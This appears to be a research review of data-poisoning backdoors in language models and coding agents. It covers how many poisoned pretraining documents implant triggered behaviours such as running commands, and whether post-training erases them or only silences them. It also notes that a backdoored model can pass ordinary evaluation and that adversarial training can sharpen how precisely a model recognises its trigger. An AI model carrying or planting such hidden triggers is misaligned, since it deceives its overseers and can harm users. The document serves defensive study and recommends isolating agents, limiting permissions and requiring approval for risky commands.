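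The order of training seems to matter. In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues mixed an equal number of refusals with the poisoned examples, and the backdoor formed anyway. The model was learning from triggered examples at the same time, so it could learn to treat triggered and untriggered requests differently. In the corrective experiments, no poisoned examples remained for the model to learn that distinction from.

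A developer can use this method only against behaviours they think to discourage. Chatbot developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but few would write examples against one particular unwanted command. The experiments also tested the method under favourable conditions. Souly and colleagues note that OpenAI's service probably adjusts relatively few weights, which may have made the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor easier to remove.

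### Which behaviours survived in chatbots

Zhang and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training to their poisoned models, then tested four behaviours. Three were still measurable when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned: producing gibberish, expressing planted beliefs and revealing the prompt's contents.

Unlike the other behaviours, compliance with harmful requests mostly did not persist. Safety training works directly against this behaviour, so the result fits the corrective experiments but has little bearing on behaviours that safety training does not cover.

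The gibberish backdoor also survived post-training with only a million poisoned tokens. That is the length of about 600 documents from the 72-model experiment, where 250 were enough to create the backdoor before any post-training. The amount of poisoned data this backdoor needs to survive post-training may therefore be close to the amount needed to create it. The comparison is rough, because a measurable effect can be much weaker than a reliable backdoor. Souly and colleagues also note that the larger models had trained on less data than is usual for their size.

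*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), tested whether backdoors survive safety training. It used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family, with behaviours such as writing code with security flaws or printing a hostile phrase. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models.

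*Sleeper Agents* inserted its backdoors through fine-tuning, so it cannot show how many poisoned pretraining documents would produce a lasting backdoor. The effect of model size varies across studies. Among the three coding agents, the 30-billion-parameter model kept the least of its backdoor after clean fine-tuning and the 7-billion-parameter model kept the most.

### Backdoors that appear after fine-tuning

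Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test so far. They planted their command backdoor only through the pretraining data and kept all three stages of post-training clean. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, each model was trained on about 500,000 short poisoned documents.

The table gives the average ASR over three seeds, again with 32 attempts per prompt. One trigger was a type of string that can occur naturally in a user's request, and the other was a rare string placed in text that the agent reads.

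| Trigger | Parameters | End of pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary string | 600 million | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 600 million | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
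| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

ASR rose in every row during fine-tuning on clean data. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the models learning the conversation format, which doesn't correct the link between trigger and command. The rise is therefore not evidence that clean data strengthened that link.

ASRs measured before fine-tuning were also poor predictors of ASRs afterward. For the ordinary string in the 4-billion-parameter model, three runs that differed only in the seed ended pretraining with ASRs between 1.3% and 85.0%, but after fine-tuning all three were between 83.8% and 97.7%.

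Backdoor survival increased with model size for both triggers. Every model trained on the same amount of clean data and the same amount of poisoned data, so the larger models did not see more poison. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen link through post-training. They expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

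With another kind of poisoned document at the same 0.1% rate, the 4-billion-parameter model's final ASR was 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one. The amount of poisoned data needed to backdoor a deployed agent therefore depends on how the documents express the behaviour, even when their token count is fixed.

Ordinary evaluation would not have revealed any of these backdoors. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to the test tasks when the trigger was absent. At every size, the poisoned models' average score on general benchmarks was within one point of an unpoisoned model's. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, with or without the trigger.

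### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Preference training barely changed ASR in these agents. The stage was short and covered safety preferences, which have little to do with choosing commands. Clean preference training had a much larger effect in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Poisoning 2% of a model's fine-tuning data gave it an ASR above 90%. After clean preference training, a separate model that rates harmfulness gave overlapping scores to responses with and without the trigger.

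The likely reason is that this backdoor made responses more harmful, which safety preferences discourage. Hu and colleagues' agents had also learned their backdoor in pretraining, and their preference stage may have been too short. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

If the reinforcement learning tasks don't contain the trigger, the model doesn't show the backdoored behaviour during training, so no reward or penalty acts on it directly. The backdoor can then weaken only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

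The results for the three coding agents fit this reasoning. Each started with an ASR of 100%. The developer then applied 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Parameters | Before post-training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

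Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of a session, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each test used only 100 prompts, so the six extra successes could easily be chance. *Sleeper Agents* also reports a slight rise after reinforcement learning in one configuration, with noise and improved capability as possible explanations. The study of coding agents cites *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which found that task-based reinforcement learning improved two other kinds of agent without changing ASR much.

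Fine-tuning cut ASR in the coding agents but raised it in Hu and colleagues' agents. The coding agents' backdoors were already in the format of the final task, so fine-tuning could not reveal them by teaching a new format. In Hu and colleagues' agents, fine-tuning may have weakened the link between trigger and behavior but also made it visible, and their measurements capture only the net effect.

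The coding agents are also an imperfect stand-in for pretraining poison because a developer would notice the damage from inserting the backdoor. It cut the number of software tasks the largest agent solved from 101 to 20 out of 300.

### The required dose depends on the stage

Testing for a backdoor before post-training can make the required number of poisoned documents look too low or too high. Post-training may weaken a behaviour that is already visible in the pretrained model, in which case the attacker needs more documents than the test suggests. If the behaviour depends on a format the model hasn't learned yet, the test will miss a backdoor that works later.

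| Stage at which researchers measured success | Backdoor | Poison in pretraining | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of pretraining | Gibberish, up to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Worked |
| After fine-tuning and preference training | Gibberish, up to 7 billion parameters | 1 million tokens, the length of about 600 such documents | Still measurable |
| End of pretraining | Command after a rare string, 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 documents | ASR of 0.4% |
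| After all post-training | Command after a rare string, 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 documents | ASR of 10.5% |
| After all post-training | Command after a rare string, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 documents | ASR of 1.4%, one run |
| After all post-training | Command after an ordinary string, 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 documents | ASR of 92.7% |
| After all post-training | Command after an ordinary string, 4 billion parameters | 250 documents | ASR of 0%, one run |

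The figure of 250 documents is for a gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining, and it is weak evidence about a deployed model. Souly and colleagues state that they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. For the command backdoor with the ordinary string, the 4-billion-parameter runs show only that the required number of poisoned documents is between 250 and about 500,000.

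In the toy model from earlier sections, a backdoor needs a fixed amount of learning to work. If post-training keeps a fraction r of what the model learned, then

dose for the deployed model = dose at the end of pretraining / r

If clean post-training kept half of the poisoning's effect, a backdoor would need twice as many poisoned documents, and if it kept a tenth, the number would rise from 250 to 2,500. This relationship would fail if corrective training taught the model to suppress the behaviour however well it had learned it, and there might then be no number of pretraining documents that is enough.

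The lower-dose results from Hu and colleagues are too noisy to estimate r. The 4-billion-parameter agent's ASR was higher with 2,500 poisoned documents than with 50,000 (1.4% against 0.8%). One run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens ended with an ASR of 20.8%, while three runs with 500,000 documents in 100 billion tokens averaged 4.0% and reached at most 9.4%. The extra clean data might explain part of this difference, but variation between seeds is probably the main cause.

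A low ASR after post-training can still matter if the model meets the trigger often. With 2,500 documents, about 0.07% of individual responses contained the command. If every encounter had an independent chance of 0.07%, the probability of at least one success in n encounters would be

1 − (1 − 0.0007)ⁿ

which is about 7% after 100 encounters and 50% after 1,000. The estimate comes from about 20 responses in a single run, so the true rate could be well above or below it. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checks on the agent's actions that work whether or not post-training removed the backdoor, such as isolating the agent, limiting its permissions and requiring approval for risky commands.

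### Silent and erased backdoors

An ASR of zero can mean that a backdoor is either silent or erased. A silent backdoor has no visible effect when triggered, but the weights still hold something that could bring the behaviour back. If the backdoor is erased, the model is no closer to the behaviour than one that never trained on the poison.

A model can have a backdoor that does not appear in tests. In the agents by Hu and colleagues, the model has learned the link between trigger and behaviour but cannot yet express it. A backdoor can also be too weak to appear in the number of attempts a tester makes, or later training may suppress the behaviour without removing what caused it.

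Corrective training of the Pythia models may be an example of suppression. Souly and colleagues used LoRA for the instruction stage, and apparently for the corrective stage too. If they used it for both, the original weights still contained the whole backdoor, and removing the weights that LoRA added would bring it back. They did not test the effect of further training.

Safety training can also reduce the range of inputs that activate a backdoor without removing it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more accurately. Adversarial training uses inputs designed to provoke the unwanted behaviour, so a model can learn to behave well on those inputs, and do better on tests, while still responding to the exact trigger.

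The clearest evidence of backdoors returning comes from models that classify images. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that an attacker makes dormant before releasing a model, so that ordinary fine-tuning brings them back. They applied several defences and then fine-tuned the models again on clean data. One defence had reduced ASR to between 0.3% and 3.8%, but this fine-tuning raised it to between 7% and 47%. Another, which removes parts of the network that clean images rarely use, cut ASR from 87% to 20% and clean accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further clean training restored the accuracy but also raised ASR to 48%.

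These results do not mean that every suppressed backdoor returns. The attacker in this study controlled the released weights, unlike someone who posts documents on the web. Older attacks of the same kind often failed when the developer fine-tuned the whole model, with ASRs of 1 to 3%. Even the new attack almost stopped working when the fine-tuning images came from a sufficiently different dataset. One specialised defence found the backdoor in all five models of the type it was built for, and reduced ASR to about 2% with little loss of accuracy.

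For language models, a direct way to tell silence from erasure would be to measure how easily the behaviour comes back. Researchers could take a model whose backdoor post-training seems to have removed, together with an unpoisoned model that went through the same post-training. They would fine-tune both on the same poisoned examples and record how many each needs to reach a chosen ASR. The share of the original learning that remains could then be expressed as

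saving = 1 − (examples needed to restore the backdoor / examples needed to teach it to the clean model)

If the clean model needs 60 examples and the treated one needs 15, the saving is 75% and the backdoor was silent. A saving near zero would suggest that post-training had erased it. Fine-tuning both models further on clean data and measuring ASR again would show whether the behaviour returns without new poison.

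It also helps to record the probability that the model gives to the implanted behaviour before and after each stage. In the study of coding agents, variants of one backdoored model with a similar B · C measure kept an ASR of between 23% and 95% after fine-tuning, depending on how probable the implanted behaviour had been beforehand. All these measurements require the trigger, so researchers can use them to compare post-training methods on backdoors they planted themselves, but not to show that a model is free of unknown backdoors.
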